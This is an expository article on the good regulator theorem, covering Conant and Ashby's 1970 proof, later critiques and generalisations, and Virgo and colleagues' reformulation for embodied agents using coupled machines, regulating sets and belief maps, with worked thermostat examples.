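# The good regulator theorem for embodied agents and its statement in Markov categories

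## Conant and Ashby's claim that a good regulator is a model

A regulator is a system that keeps some quantity or state within acceptable bounds. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and an animal's body regulates the temperature of its blood. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that whatever regulates a system well must be a model of that system. This claim became known as the good regulator theorem. Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

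Conant and Ashby's paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024). Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, reports that psychologists have taken it as proof that the brain needs internal models to deal with its environment, and that a robotics paper for new graduate students cites it to show that learning an optimal policy involves learning a model. The mathematics supports much less than these claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in the paper's title, and they prove a different theorem that uses a different meaning of "model".

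### Why control might need a model

The simplest thermostat is a switch that turns the heater on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. It works even though nothing in it corresponds to the weather, the thickness of the walls or the power of the heater. Its weakness is that the room has to get cold before the heater comes on.

If the thermostat also has a sensor on the outside wall and a table that gives a heater setting for each outdoor temperature, it can act before the room cools. The right settings depend on facts about the house, such as how fast heat escapes on a freezing day and how much warmth each setting delivers. Somebody could therefore work out a good deal about the house from a correct table. In a case like this, it is natural to think that the regulator has to be a model of what it regulates, because the settings must change with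 the weather to match the heat loss.

Conant and Ashby illustrate the same distinction with a cow. In what they call error-controlled regulation, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat only after the blood has cooled. But if someone drives a stream of ice-cold air past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. They call this cause-controlled regulation and write mainly about it. They consider it better because a regulator that responds only after an error can never remove all variation from the outcome.

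Conant and Ashby also had practical reasons for wanting a proof. Engineers in 1970 were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flows of money between banks. They hoped the models would help, but a sponsor could always object that some other method was better and the model a waste of time. A theorem would settle the matter in the modeller's favour. It would also apply to the brain. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, and Conant and Ashby wanted to prove that it must, so that neurophysiologists would know what to look for. They called the prospect a "theoretical neurology".

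### The set-up of the 1970 theorem

They start from five ingredients taken from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff: disturbances, a regulator, the rest of the system, the possible outcomes, and a subset of the outcomes that count as good. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle of flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The regulator is whatever goes on in the hunter's brain, the system is the dynamics of bird and gun, and the good outcomes are those in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter regulates well if the outcome is good whatever the disturbance.

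For the proof, Conant and Ashby drop most of this and keep only a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. The system is in state s with probability p(s). The regulator responds with action r with probability p(r|s), so it has a separate rule, possibly a random one, for each state. The state and action together determine the outcome, z = out(s, r). Conant and Ashby call this function ψ, but it is called *out* here because Virgo and colleagues use ψ for beliefs. (Virgo and colleagues also give S, R and Z other meanings.) Time plays no part in this setup.

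The good outcomes disappear as well. Conant and Ashby mention three ways to judge a regulator: whether the outcome always lies in the good subset, whether the outcomes have a small enough root-mean-square on some numerical scale, and whether the entropy of the outcome is small. They choose the last. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes with positive probability. The unit is the bit. A certain outcome has entropy 0, the toss of a fair coin has entropy 1, and a draw from eight equally likely outcomes has entropy 3. Entropy has the advantage that it applies even where outcomes have names and no numbers, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. A regulator is optimal, in the sense of the theorem, if no other choice of p(r|s) gives a lower H(Z).

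This is a strange definition of success, because it ignores which outcome the regulator brings about. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat almost always drives a room to 350 °F and so produces an outcome with very low entropy. Low entropy is therefore at best one part of good regulation. Thobani offers a charitable reading, on which keeping the outcome within a narrow range is the hard part and the location of that range is a matter of choice. This reading fits many machines, where someone can turn a dial to move the range once the variation is under control, but it doesn't fit the hunter, who could miss every bird and still meet the definition perfectly.

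### The lemma and the theorem

Most of the proof establishes the lemma that all the actions an optimal regulator ever uses in a given system state lead to the same outcome.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes plays r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes z₁ and z₂, labelled so that p(z₁) ≥ p(z₂). Changing the regulator to play r₁ slightly more often in state s, and r₂ correspondingly less often, raises p(z₁) by some amount Δ, lowers p(z₂) by Δ, and leaves the probability of every other outcome unchanged.

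Pushing the two probabilities further apart in this way always lowers the entropy H(Z). If t is their sum, which stays the same, and p is the larger of them, together they contribute −p log p − (t − p) log(t − p) to the entropy. The slope of this contribution in p is log((t − p)/p), which is negative once p is more than half of t. The altered regulator therefore does better than the original, which was assumed to be optimal, and this contradiction proves the lemma.

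The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to choose at random among actions in a given state, as long as those actions all produce the same outcome. To get from the lemma to the theorem, Conant and Ashby remove this randomness, which they regard as needless complexity. For each state they keep one of the actions in use, give it probability 1, and give all the others probability 0. Every outcome keeps the same probability, so the entropy stays at its minimum. The resulting "simplest optimal regulator" chooses its actions by a function h from S to R, which assigns exactly one action to each system state.

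To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities, but they never use this assumption in the argument. They relax their other assumption, that p(s) is fixed. If the statistics of the system drift slowly, the best h drifts with them, and the regulator needs a model that changes over time.

### A small example

Take a system with three equally likely states, 1, 2 and 3, and a regulator with two actions, a and b. The outcome is 0 or 1, as follows.

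| System state | Outcome after a | Outcome after b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that always plays a gets outcome 0 in states 1 and 2 and outcome 1 in state 3. These outcomes have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the outcome entropy is 0.918 bits. A regulator that plays a in state 2 and b in state 3 gets outcome 0 every time, whatever it does in state 1, so the outcome entropy is 0.

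The lemma also applies to intermediate cases, such as a regulator that plays a in state 2 and tosses a fair coin between a and b in state 3. Outcome 1 then has probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.650 bits. Because the coin mixes two actions with different outcomes, the lemma implies that this regulator cannot be optimal. The proof also gives a way to improve it, which is to make the more probable outcome, 0, even more probable by shifting weight from a to b in state 3. Every such shift lowers the entropy, which reaches 0 when the regulator always plays b in that state.

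Conant and Ashby remark that finding the best regulator means searching among functions from S to R. This example has eight such functions, since each of the three states is assigned one of two actions. Six give an entropy of 0.918 and two give an entropy of 0. The two best functions differ only in the action they assign to state 1.

State 1 also provides a counterexample to the paper's title. A regulator that plays a in state 2, plays b in state 3 and tosses a coin to choose between them in state 1 has entropy 0, the lowest possible, so it is a good regulator by the paper's measure. But it is not a model in the paper's sense, because its action in state 1 is sometimes a and sometimes b, and so is not a function of the system's state.

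### How much the proof shows

In their comments on the theorem, Conant and Ashby allow that other regulators may be just as successful as the simplest one, but call them "unnecessarily complex". So the "every" in their title covers only optimal regulators with no unnecessary randomness. This is Virgo and colleagues' main complaint about the proof. Thobani puts the point more sharply, saying that if a system has a good regulator, then it has at least one good regulator whose action is a function of the state. Thobani also doubts that the regulator without randomness is the simplest in any sense an engineer would care about, since a noiseless device can take more work to build than a noisy one.

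Critics have objected more to the word "model." Conant and Ashby spend several pages on what it might mean. They consider a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map on which only the connections are accurate, and find no natural boundary between models and other things. They then try isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, but find that it has nearly as many versions. They remark that an author might seem able to make a title like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions. They settle on a version given by the function h, which maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

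A mapping of this kind can discard almost all information about the system. In the example above, a regulator that plays a in states 1 and 2 and b in state 3 is optimal and simple, but one cannot tell from the action a whether the system was in state 1 or state 2. The regulator is therefore not "isomorphic with the system", the phrase Conant and Ashby use in their abstract. Thobani gives an extreme example, a golf putt on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's location, so the theorem holds, but the fixed putter carries no information about where the hole is. Harwood makes the same observation about constant regulators and prefers to treat the theorem as a fact about random variables and entropy.

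Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects from the opposite direction. A regulator that simply copies its input, so that its action is the state of the system, counts as a model of that system, however complicated the system is. Both objections are sound, and both arise because the regulator responds to s directly, so the proof does not distinguish a regulator that has worked something out about the system from one that has merely been given that information. Without the word "model", the theorem is that a regulator with full information about the system never needs to randomise.

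The theorem has a stronger consequence when each state has just one action that leads to the desired outcome and no two states share that action. Then h is one-to-one, so the regulator's action reveals the state. But whether these conditions hold depends on the function out, and Conant and Ashby assume nothing about it.

Readers have also found the paper hard to follow. In a 2016 blog post, the mathematician John Baez wrote that he got stuck on it because Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He ended the post with a guess at the core of the theorem. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, repeats the criticism and says that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the main claim.

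### Regulators that see only part of the system

Wentworth's other objection concerns the regulator's input. Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives some input connected with the disturbances, but in the proof they replace it with one that responds to the state s itself, without mentioning that this changes the problem. Harwood illustrates the restriction with a system whose state is a string of ten bits. The theorem applies to a regulator that receives all ten but does not cover one that receives only the first five.

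Part of this problem is easy to fix. Let X be the regulator's input, and suppose that X determines the system's state s. Wentworth observes that the original proof still works, so the action of a simple optimal regulator depends on X only through s. This result is a little more interesting than the original, because such a regulator behaves exactly like one that first reconstructs the state from its input and then acts on the result, although it need not contain any such reconstruction.

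When the input leaves the state uncertain, Wentworth changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility, the average value of the outcome on some scale of preference. The best action then depends on the input x only through p(s|x), the probabilities of the system's states given that input. If two inputs give the same probabilities, the same actions are best for both, and a regulator without needless variation chooses the same action for both.

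Wentworth was unsure whether the result would still hold if the objective were changed back to entropy. Expected utility can be maximized separately for each input, but entropy cannot be minimized this way, because the best response to one input depends on how the regulator responds to the others. For example, if two inputs are equally likely and the regulator always produces outcome 0 after one and outcome 1 after the other, the entropy of the outcome is 0 given either input but 1 bit overall.

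In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proved that the result still holds. In this version the regulator receives x, the state of the system depends on x with some randomness, and the outcome may be random even when the state and action are given. If the regulator's behaviour is fixed for every input except one, where it mixes two actions, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of two distributions, one for each action. Entropy is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than at least one of them. Mixing can therefore be optimal only if the two distributions are the same, in which case either action alone would do equally well.

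The same reasoning applies when two inputs give the same probabilities over the system's states. We can treat them as a single input, and a regulator that responds to them differently is in effect randomising between two actions. So a good regulator's action is a function of p(s|x), whether the goal is low entropy or high utility. Harwood's proof also does not assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

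Harwood notes that the result constrains only the regulator's behaviour, meaning which actions go with which inputs, and not its internal workings. Both a lookup table and a device that computes probabilities could satisfy it.

To draw a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth needed a richer setup. The regulator receives an input X that carries information about the system S, and stores a memory M. It later receives a second input Y and must choose its action using only M and Y. For example, a navigator might study a chart (X) of a coast (S), take notes (M), and later have to steer using only the notes and a message naming the destination port (Y). Since the message could name any port, the notes have to cover the whole coast. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally, that M holds as little information as optimal action allows, and that Y is varied enough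 that whenever two values of X give different probabilities over S, at least one value of Y calls for different actions. M must then differ between those two values of X, or the regulator could not act optimally for that Y. If two values of X give the same probabilities over S, M must be the same for both, or it would hold more information than it needs. M therefore encodes p(s|x) and nothing else.

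This deserves to be called a model far more than the function h does, but the result requires strong conditions. An ordinary thermostat has a single task, so no later message makes it worthwhile to retain more than that task requires, and few animals or machines keep their memories as small as possible. Ruffini uses a different definition, in which a regulator contains a model of the world if the shortest program that describes the world becomes shorter once the regulator is given. Ruffini shows that when a regulator makes the world's output much simpler than it would otherwise be, pairs of world and regulator that share little information become very improbable, given a prior that favours short programs. This result covers individual systems and does not assume linearity, but it is probabilistic, so single exceptions remain possible. A third approach, the internal model principle from control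 theory, is a family of results in which a successful controller contains a model of whatever disturbs it, under assumptions that each version specifies.

None of the entropy versions allows for feedback. A commenter on Harwood's explanation pointed out that a room thermostat measures the outcome Z, the temperature of the room, and never measures S. A commenter on the later post added that a thermostat holds the temperature without modelling or learning anything, and asked for one practical example to which the theorem applies. Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model, of interest for thinking about agents but of little use for building thermostats. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves the theorem with little application to anything that acts, senses the result and acts again, as every animal does.

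### Agents with no apparent model

Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building systems with some of their properties, have produced many agents that do their tasks without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues cite examples from Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer. Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described imaginary vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their wheels. In one, each of two light sensors drives the motor on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. No part of this vehicle looks like a map of where the lamps are. Beer used simulated evolution to produce agents with small neural networks, which move left and right beneath falling objects and do not learn during the task. The successful agents catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer explained this success through the joint dynamics of network,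 body and falling object, without first assuming that the network contained a model of the objects.

These agents count against the lesson that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, but they do not refute the theorem itself. The vehicle falls outside the theorem's assumptions because it receives only two readings of brightness, far less than the full state of its surroundings. The lesson was that success at regulation implies a sufficiently similar model, whether someone built it on purpose or it took shape as the regulator improved. This is nearly trivial in the weak sense of "model", since even a fixed putter has one, but Braitenberg's vehicle appears to be a counterexample in the ordinary sense.

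Ashby's work influenced both sides of this disagreement. His book *Design for a Brain* gave artificial life the idea of a viability boundary, the edge of the region of states in which an organism can stay alive. Researchers who built on that idea tended to explain behaviour through the coupling of agent and environment, without appealing to models, while those who built on the 1970 paper came to see models in all kinds of systems.

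At the artificial life conference ALIFE in October 2025, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci presented a theorem that covers agents of this kind. Whenever an agent keeps itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about that environment, although the beliefs may be trivial.

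## Agents and environments as coupled machines, and what counts as regulation

An agent's actions change the world, the world affects the agent's sensors, and the sensor values influence what the agent does next. Researchers in robotics and artificial life call this the sensorimotor loop. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) traces it to the "function-circle", the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's diagram of how an animal and its surroundings act on each other.

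*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) describes one turn of the loop in three stages. The world's state produces a sensor value, the sensor value leads to an action, and the action and the world's state together produce the world's next state. Each stage may involve chance. The agent in this version has no memory, since its action depends only on the latest sensor value.

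Virgo and colleagues need an agent with an internal state that can carry something over from one step to the next, because an observer will later interpret this state. They therefore build the loop from two machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. A machine here is anything with a state that changes in discrete steps in response to an input. Their machines are deterministic, so the same state and input always give the same result.

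### The two machines and how they couple

The machines communicate through the set A of actions the agent can take and the set S of values its sensors can have.

The agent is a Moore machine, which consists of a set X of states and two functions:

- the readout r: X → A, which gives the action the agent takes in each state;
- the update u: X × S → X, which gives the agent's next state from its present state and the sensor value.

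The environment is a Mealy machine, which consists of a set Y of states and a single function e: Y × A → Y × S. Given the environment's present state and the agent's action, e gives the environment's next state and the sensor value. Unlike a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its state, a Mealy machine can produce output that also depends on its current input.

Running the two together gives the coupled system. Its states are the pairs (x, y) in X × Y, and its update map is

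h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

In each time step, the agent in state x first takes the action r(x). The environment responds by moving from y to y′ and producing the sensor value s. The agent then moves to its new state, u(x, s). Nothing enters from outside, so the starting pair fixes everything that happens afterwards. (Where Virgo and colleagues define the coupled system, they print the type of e as Y × S → Y × A. This is a slip, since the formula gives e an action and takes a sensor value from it.)

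One example is a thermostat in a room with five possible temperatures, 0 to 4. The thermostat is the agent, and it has two states, h and c. It heats the room by one step in state h and cools it by one step in state c, except that the temperature cannot go above 4 or below 0. The sensor gives L (low) if the new temperature is 0 or 1, and H (high) otherwise. After L the agent goes into state h, and after H it goes into state c, whatever its previous state.

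Suppose the agent is in state h and the temperature is 1. The agent heats, the temperature rises to 2, the sensor gives H, and the agent goes into state c. The pair (h,1) therefore leads to (c,2), written (h,1) → (c,2) to avoid confusing the state h with the update map h. The table gives the successors of all ten pairs.

| Temperature | Successor if the agent is in state h | Successor if the agent is in state c |
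|---|---|---|
| 0 | (h,1) | (h,0) |
| 1 | (c,2) | (h,0) |
| 2 | (c,3) | (h,1) |
| 3 | (c,4) | (c,2) |
| 4 | (c,4) | (c,3) |

Conant and Ashby's proof does not cover this thermostat, because its sensor has only two values for five temperatures and measures the result of the agent's own action.

### Why the machines are of different kinds

Two Mealy machines cannot always be connected to each other. *Dependent Directed Wiring Diagrams for Composing Instantaneous Systems* (D'Angelo and Libkind, 2025) gives an example in which each machine's output depends immediately on the other's, so neither output can be computed first. The thermostat would have the same problem if it reacted to the sensor within the same step, heating on L and cooling on H. At temperature 1, neither action would be consistent with this rule. If the agent heats, the temperature becomes 2 and the sensor gives H, so the agent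 should have cooled. If it cools, the temperature becomes 0 and the sensor gives L, so it should have heated.

A Moore machine avoids the circularity because its output depends only on its state. Two Moore machines can always be coupled, as D'Angelo and Libkind explain, but using them for both agent and environment would make the set-up slightly less general. The sensor value could then depend only on the environment's state at the start of the step, not on the action the agent has just taken. In the example, the reading would be one step old, and the room would swing between 0 and 3 when it could have alternated between 1 and 2.

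The agent could instead be a Mealy machine and the environment a Moore machine. The sensor would then report the present temperature, the agent would react at once, and the room would again settle into alternating between 1 and 2. Virgo and colleagues note that this reversal would require only small changes to their results, and that nothing about a Moore machine is especially "agent-like". *The semibicategory of Moore automata* (Boccali, Femić and colleagues, 2023) treats every Moore machine as a Mealy machine whose output ignores its current input, and describes the two kinds as essentially equivalent.

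Biehl and Virgo (2022) earlier used a Moore machine for the agent in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the relevant state.) Their Moore machines can change state at random, and they consider these machines general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

### The good set

To say whether the agent regulates anything, an observer has to specify which states are acceptable. Virgo and colleagues do this with a good set G, a subset of X × Y whose members are pairs of an agent state and an environment state.

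Pairs may seem an odd choice for a thermostat, since people usually care about the room and not about the state of the device. But a goal that concerns only the environment is easy to express in this form. If the acceptable temperatures are 1 and 2, the good set contains every pair with one of those temperatures, whatever the agent's state:

G = {(h,1), (c,1), (h,2), (c,2)}.

Regulation of one's own body works the same way with the roles reversed. Suppose the agent is an animal whose state x includes its body temperature, and the observer accepts temperatures between 36 °C and 38 °C. The good set then contains every pair (x, y) whose x has a temperature in this range, whatever the weather or other features of y.

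McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, use a similar construction for organisms in continuous time. They start with limits on the organism's own variables, such as the concentration of a chemical in a cell, and extend the resulting region uniformly across all variables without limits. This follows Ashby's idea of a viability boundary.

A set of pairs can also express goals that involve the agent and the environment jointly. For a camouflaged animal, the good pairs might be those in which its skin colour matches the background. A list of acceptable skin colours or acceptable backgrounds could not express this goal.

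The good set G restores the distinction between good and bad outcomes that Conant and Ashby dropped when they chose entropy as the measure of regulation. A thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F now fails as a regulator if the observer leaves that temperature out of G.

### Forward-closed sets and regulating sets

A good set by itself does not settle whether the agent succeeds, because the system may begin in the good set and then leave it. In the example with good temperatures 1 and 2, the four good pairs have different futures:

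- (h,1) → (c,2) → (h,1), and so on forever, so the temperature stays good;
- (h,2) → (c,3), because the agent heats a room that is already at 2;
- (c,1) → (h,0), because the agent cools a room that is already at 1.

Success depends on the starting state of the whole coupled system, not on the temperature alone. A room at 2 stays within bounds if the agent is in state c, but leaves them on the next step if the agent is in state h.

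Virgo and colleagues handle this with forward-closed sets. A set V of pairs is forward-closed if h(x, y) is in V whenever (x, y) is in V, so once the system is inside V, it never leaves. Control theorists usually call these sets positively invariant.

A regulating set R is a set of pairs that is non-empty, forward-closed and contained in G. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists. Without the non-empty condition, every agent would count as a good regulator, because the empty set is forward-closed and contained in every good set.

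With good temperatures 1 and 2, the thermostat has exactly one regulating set, {(h,1), (c,2)}. No regulating set can contain (h,2) or (c,1), since their successors are outside G. Each of the remaining pairs leads to the other, so a regulating set that contains one must contain both.

McShaffrey and Beer similarly divide starting states into asymptotically viable ones, from which the organism survives indefinitely, and transiently viable ones, from which it dies at some later time. In their models the organism ceases to exist when it crosses the boundary, whereas Virgo and colleagues' machines keep running outside the good set. The thermostat that starts at (h,2), for instance, goes to (c,3), returns to (c,2), and never leaves the good set again. A regulating set still can't include (h,2), because the definition allows no excursions from the good set.

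### Finding the largest regulating set

A wider range of good temperatures allows more regulating sets. If temperatures 0 to 3 are all good, G contains eight pairs. We can find the largest regulating set by starting with G and repeatedly removing every pair whose successor lies outside the current set, until no such pair remains.

On the first pass, only (h,3) goes, because it leads to (c,4). On the second pass nothing goes, because none of the remaining pairs leads to (h,3). This leaves seven pairs:

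{(h,0), (h,1), (h,2), (c,0), (c,1), (c,2), (c,3)}.

The procedure never removes a pair that belongs to a regulating set, because the first pass removes only pairs that leave G in one step, the second only pairs that leave it within two steps, and so on. When the procedure stops, the successor of every remaining pair also remains, so the remaining set is forward-closed. If any pairs remain, they form the largest regulating set; otherwise, no regulating set exists.

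*Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (Janak and Açıkmeşe, 2019) gives an equivalent procedure for any system in which a function determines the next state, and applies it to keeping the density of a swarm within bounds. It also states that a starting state stays acceptable forever exactly when it belongs to the largest forward-closed subset of the acceptable states, which is what makes the result useful. The procedure must stop if there are finitely many pairs, since every pass before the last removes at least one. If there are infinitely many, it may run forever, and stopping early guarantees safety for only a limited number of steps.

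The largest regulating set is also the union of all regulating sets. Any pair in the union belongs to some regulating set, and its successor is in the same set, so the union is forward-closed. In *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, Wang and Axehill (2026) prove the corresponding result for linear systems with disturbances, where a set is invariant only if every possible successor stays inside it. They characterise the largest such set as a greatest fixed point. Likewise, for the thermostat, if F(V) is the set of good pairs whose successors lie in V, then the largest regulating set is the largest V for which F(V) = V.

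The deletion procedure can also show that an agent fails to regulate. Suppose the thermostat is wired backwards, so that L leads to c and H leads to h. It keeps cooling a cold room and heating a warm one. With good temperatures 1 and 2, the first pass removes (h,2) because it leads to (h,3), and (c,1) because it leads to (c,0). The second pass removes (h,1) because it leads to (h,2), and (c,2) because it leads to (c,1). Nothing is left, so this thermostat has no regulating set and is not a good regulator for these temperatures.

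The agent's rule is at fault, because someone free to choose the actions would keep the room within bounds by heating at 1 and cooling at 2. Wang and Axehill distinguish controlled invariance, where a designer can still choose actions that keep the state within the constraints, from positive invariance, where the system's existing dynamics must keep it there. Virgo and colleagues' definition is of the second type, because it takes the agent, the environment and the good set as given.

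### How demanding the definition is

The definition requires only that some starting state lead to permanent success, so even the wrongly wired thermostat can satisfy it. If temperatures 0 to 3 are good, the pair (c,0) is a regulating set on its own, because the agent keeps cooling, the temperature stays at 0 and the sensor keeps giving L. The thermostat therefore counts as a good regulator for this wider range, although from (h,1) it heats the room to 4 and keeps it there.

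Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, use a stricter condition, which requires the whole system to eventually enter a set of target states and remain there, whatever state it starts in. The wrongly wired thermostat fails this test when the target temperatures are 0 to 3. The correctly wired one passes even when they are only 1 and 2, because from any of the ten pairs it starts alternating between (h,1) and (c,2) within three steps.

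Any system that meets the stricter condition also has a regulating set, namely the set of states in which it eventually remains. The reverse does not hold, as the wrongly wired thermostat shows. Baltieri and colleagues also set targets only for the environment and the plant (the system under control), not for the controller's own state. Virgo and colleagues' definition is broader in both respects, so a theorem about all good regulators in their sense covers more agents, including some that few people would call good at regulating.

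### What the observer chooses

The machines and the good set determine which sets are regulating sets. But an observer has to make three choices before calling the agent a good regulator by means of a particular set.

The boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. Montúfar and colleagues draw it around the brain or controller, so that an animal's body belongs to the world. McShaffrey and Beer divide their models into whole organisms and a shared environment, and remark that any partition is possible in principle. For Biehl and Virgo, one may have to select a candidate system before asking whether it is an agent. Moving the boundary can change the description of the task. If the agent is the thermostat, it regulates the room, but if the agent is the whole house and the environment is the weather, the same process is the agent regulating its own internal temperature.

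The observer also chooses the good set. The thermostat's dynamics are the same whether the acceptable temperatures are 1 and 2 or 0 to 3. For a robot, the good set might come from the designer's specification. For an organism, it might represent a biologist's hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history.

Finally, the observer chooses a regulating set if there is more than one. With good temperatures 0 to 3, the correctly wired thermostat has fifteen. The smallest is still {(h,1), (c,2)}, and the largest has the seven pairs found by deletion. Between them lies

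{(h,0), (h,1), (c,2), (c,3)},

which contains the pairs in which the agent's state matches the sensor reading for the present temperature. The other three pairs in the largest set, (h,2), (c,0) and (c,1), can occur only at the start, since after any step the sensor has just set the agent's state. An observer who wants to include every safe start would choose the seven pairs, while one who knows that the thermostat has already been running for a step could use the four.

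Virgo and colleagues note a practical reason to sometimes take a set smaller than the largest one: in a complicated system, it may be much easier to prove that the smaller set is forward-closed. The choice matters because the beliefs an observer can attribute to the agent depend on which environment states the regulating set pairs with each agent state.

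## Reading an agent's state as a belief about its environment

Once the thermostat has settled, the room alternates between temperatures 1 and 2. Anyone who knows this can work out the temperature from the thermostat's state, because h always occurs with 1 and c with 2. Virgo and colleagues base a definition of "model" on such correspondences. An observer interprets each state of the agent as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs must change from step to step as a careful reasoner's would.

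### Being a model and having one

Conant and Ashby had a different relation in mind, a map from the system to the regulator. Baltieri and colleagues define a structure-preserving map of this kind for systems that change step by step, so that the model behaves like a simplified version of the original. The map sends each state of the original system to a state of the model, and every state of the model must correspond to at least one state of the original. The map must also respect the dynamics: running the original for one step and then applying the map has to give the same result as applying the map first and then running the model for one step. (For systems with inputs, the definition includes a map between the inputs as well.)

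In this sense, a watch with only a minute hand is a model of an ordinary watch. The map sends 3:20 to 20. One minute later, the ordinary watch shows 3:21, which the map sends to 21, and the other watch has also moved from 20 to 21.

Seth and Tsakiris (2018), in *Being a beast machine*, distinguish being a model from having one. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, illustrate the difference with the Watt governor, whose spinning weights rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close the engine's valve. An outside observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but they think it is better to say that the governor is a model of its environment. A brain has a model if it uses an internal model to predict its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz add that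 the distinction is a matter of degree, and that the hypothesis that a system has a model can be justified if it leads to new, testable predictions.

Virgo and colleagues describe their notion as a version of "having a model", because the agent's states encode beliefs. They concede that it could also count as "being a model" in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, since the beliefs are part of an observer's interpretation. No part of the thermostat makes a prediction and compares it with the sensor value, so by Seth and colleagues' standard it hardly has a model. In Virgo and colleagues' sense, an agent has a model if its states correspond to beliefs that change correctly, whatever mechanism produces the changes.

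### The belief map

The observer first chooses an attributed model, which is what the agent's beliefs are about. This is a Mealy machine with states Z and function f: Z × A → Z × S, where the actions A and sensor values S are the same as those of the real environment. For now, let the attributed model be the thermostat's actual room, so Z is the set of temperatures 0 to 4.

A belief map is a function ψ: X → 𝒫(Z), where 𝒫(Z) is the set of all subsets of Z. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). Three cases have names:

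- If ψ(x) contains a single state, the agent is certain of that state.
- If ψ(x) = Z, the agent is completely uncertain.
- If ψ(x) is the empty set, the agent's belief is absurd, because no state of the environment satisfies it. Virgo and colleagues compare this to believing that 0 = 1.

Any other set represents partial knowledge. For example, if ψ(c) = {2,3}, the agent in state c knows that the temperature is 2 or 3 but not which. The beliefs of two agent states may overlap, and several agent states may share the same belief.

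These beliefs are possibilistic, meaning that they record what can and cannot be the case but not how likely it is. Baltieri and colleagues note that such representations are less common than probabilistic ones but have a long history in control theory, artificial intelligence and automata theory. In the earlier *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) instead map each state to a probability distribution and require the distributions to change according to Bayes' theorem.

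### How a belief should change

So far ψ could be any labelling of the agent's states. To find out which labellings make sense as beliefs, Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows the function f and knows that the environment's state lies in some set B. The person takes an action a, receives a sensor value s, and reasons as follows.

1. The environment was in some state z in B, so its next state and the sensor value must together be f(z, a) for one of these z.
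2. Before looking at the sensor, I can therefore list the possible pairs of next state and sensor value, by computing f(z, a) for every z in B.
3. The sensor value was s, so I can cross out every pair with a different sensor value.
4. The next states in the remaining pairs are the ones that are still possible.

The result is the set

update(B, a, s) = {z′ ∈ Z : f(z, a) = (z′, s) for some z ∈ B}.

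Suppose the person knows that the temperature is 0, 1 or 2, and heats the room. From 0 the temperature rises to 1 and the sensor gives L, from 1 it rises to 2 and the sensor gives H, and from 2 it rises to 3 and the sensor gives H. The possible pairs of new temperature and reading are (1,L), (2,H) and (3,H). If the sensor gives H, the person knows that the new temperature is in {2,3}, and if it gives L, that it is in {1}.

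If the sensor gave H and the person now cools the room, as the thermostat would, the temperature falls to 1 or 2. The sensor gives L at 1 and H at 2, so the next reading identifies the temperature. Two readings are always enough to find the temperature from this starting point, although each distinguishes only low from high.

### Why the agent may forget

The thermostat has only two states, so an observer can attribute at most two different beliefs to it, while this person may go from {0,1,2} to {2,3} and then to {1} or {2}. Virgo and colleagues therefore allow the person to forget. After working out update(B, a, s), the person may adopt any set that contains it, and so may readmit possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. They suggest that someone might do this when the task no longer requires the extra information.

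This leads to their definition. A belief map ψ is consistent if, for every agent state x and every sensor value s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

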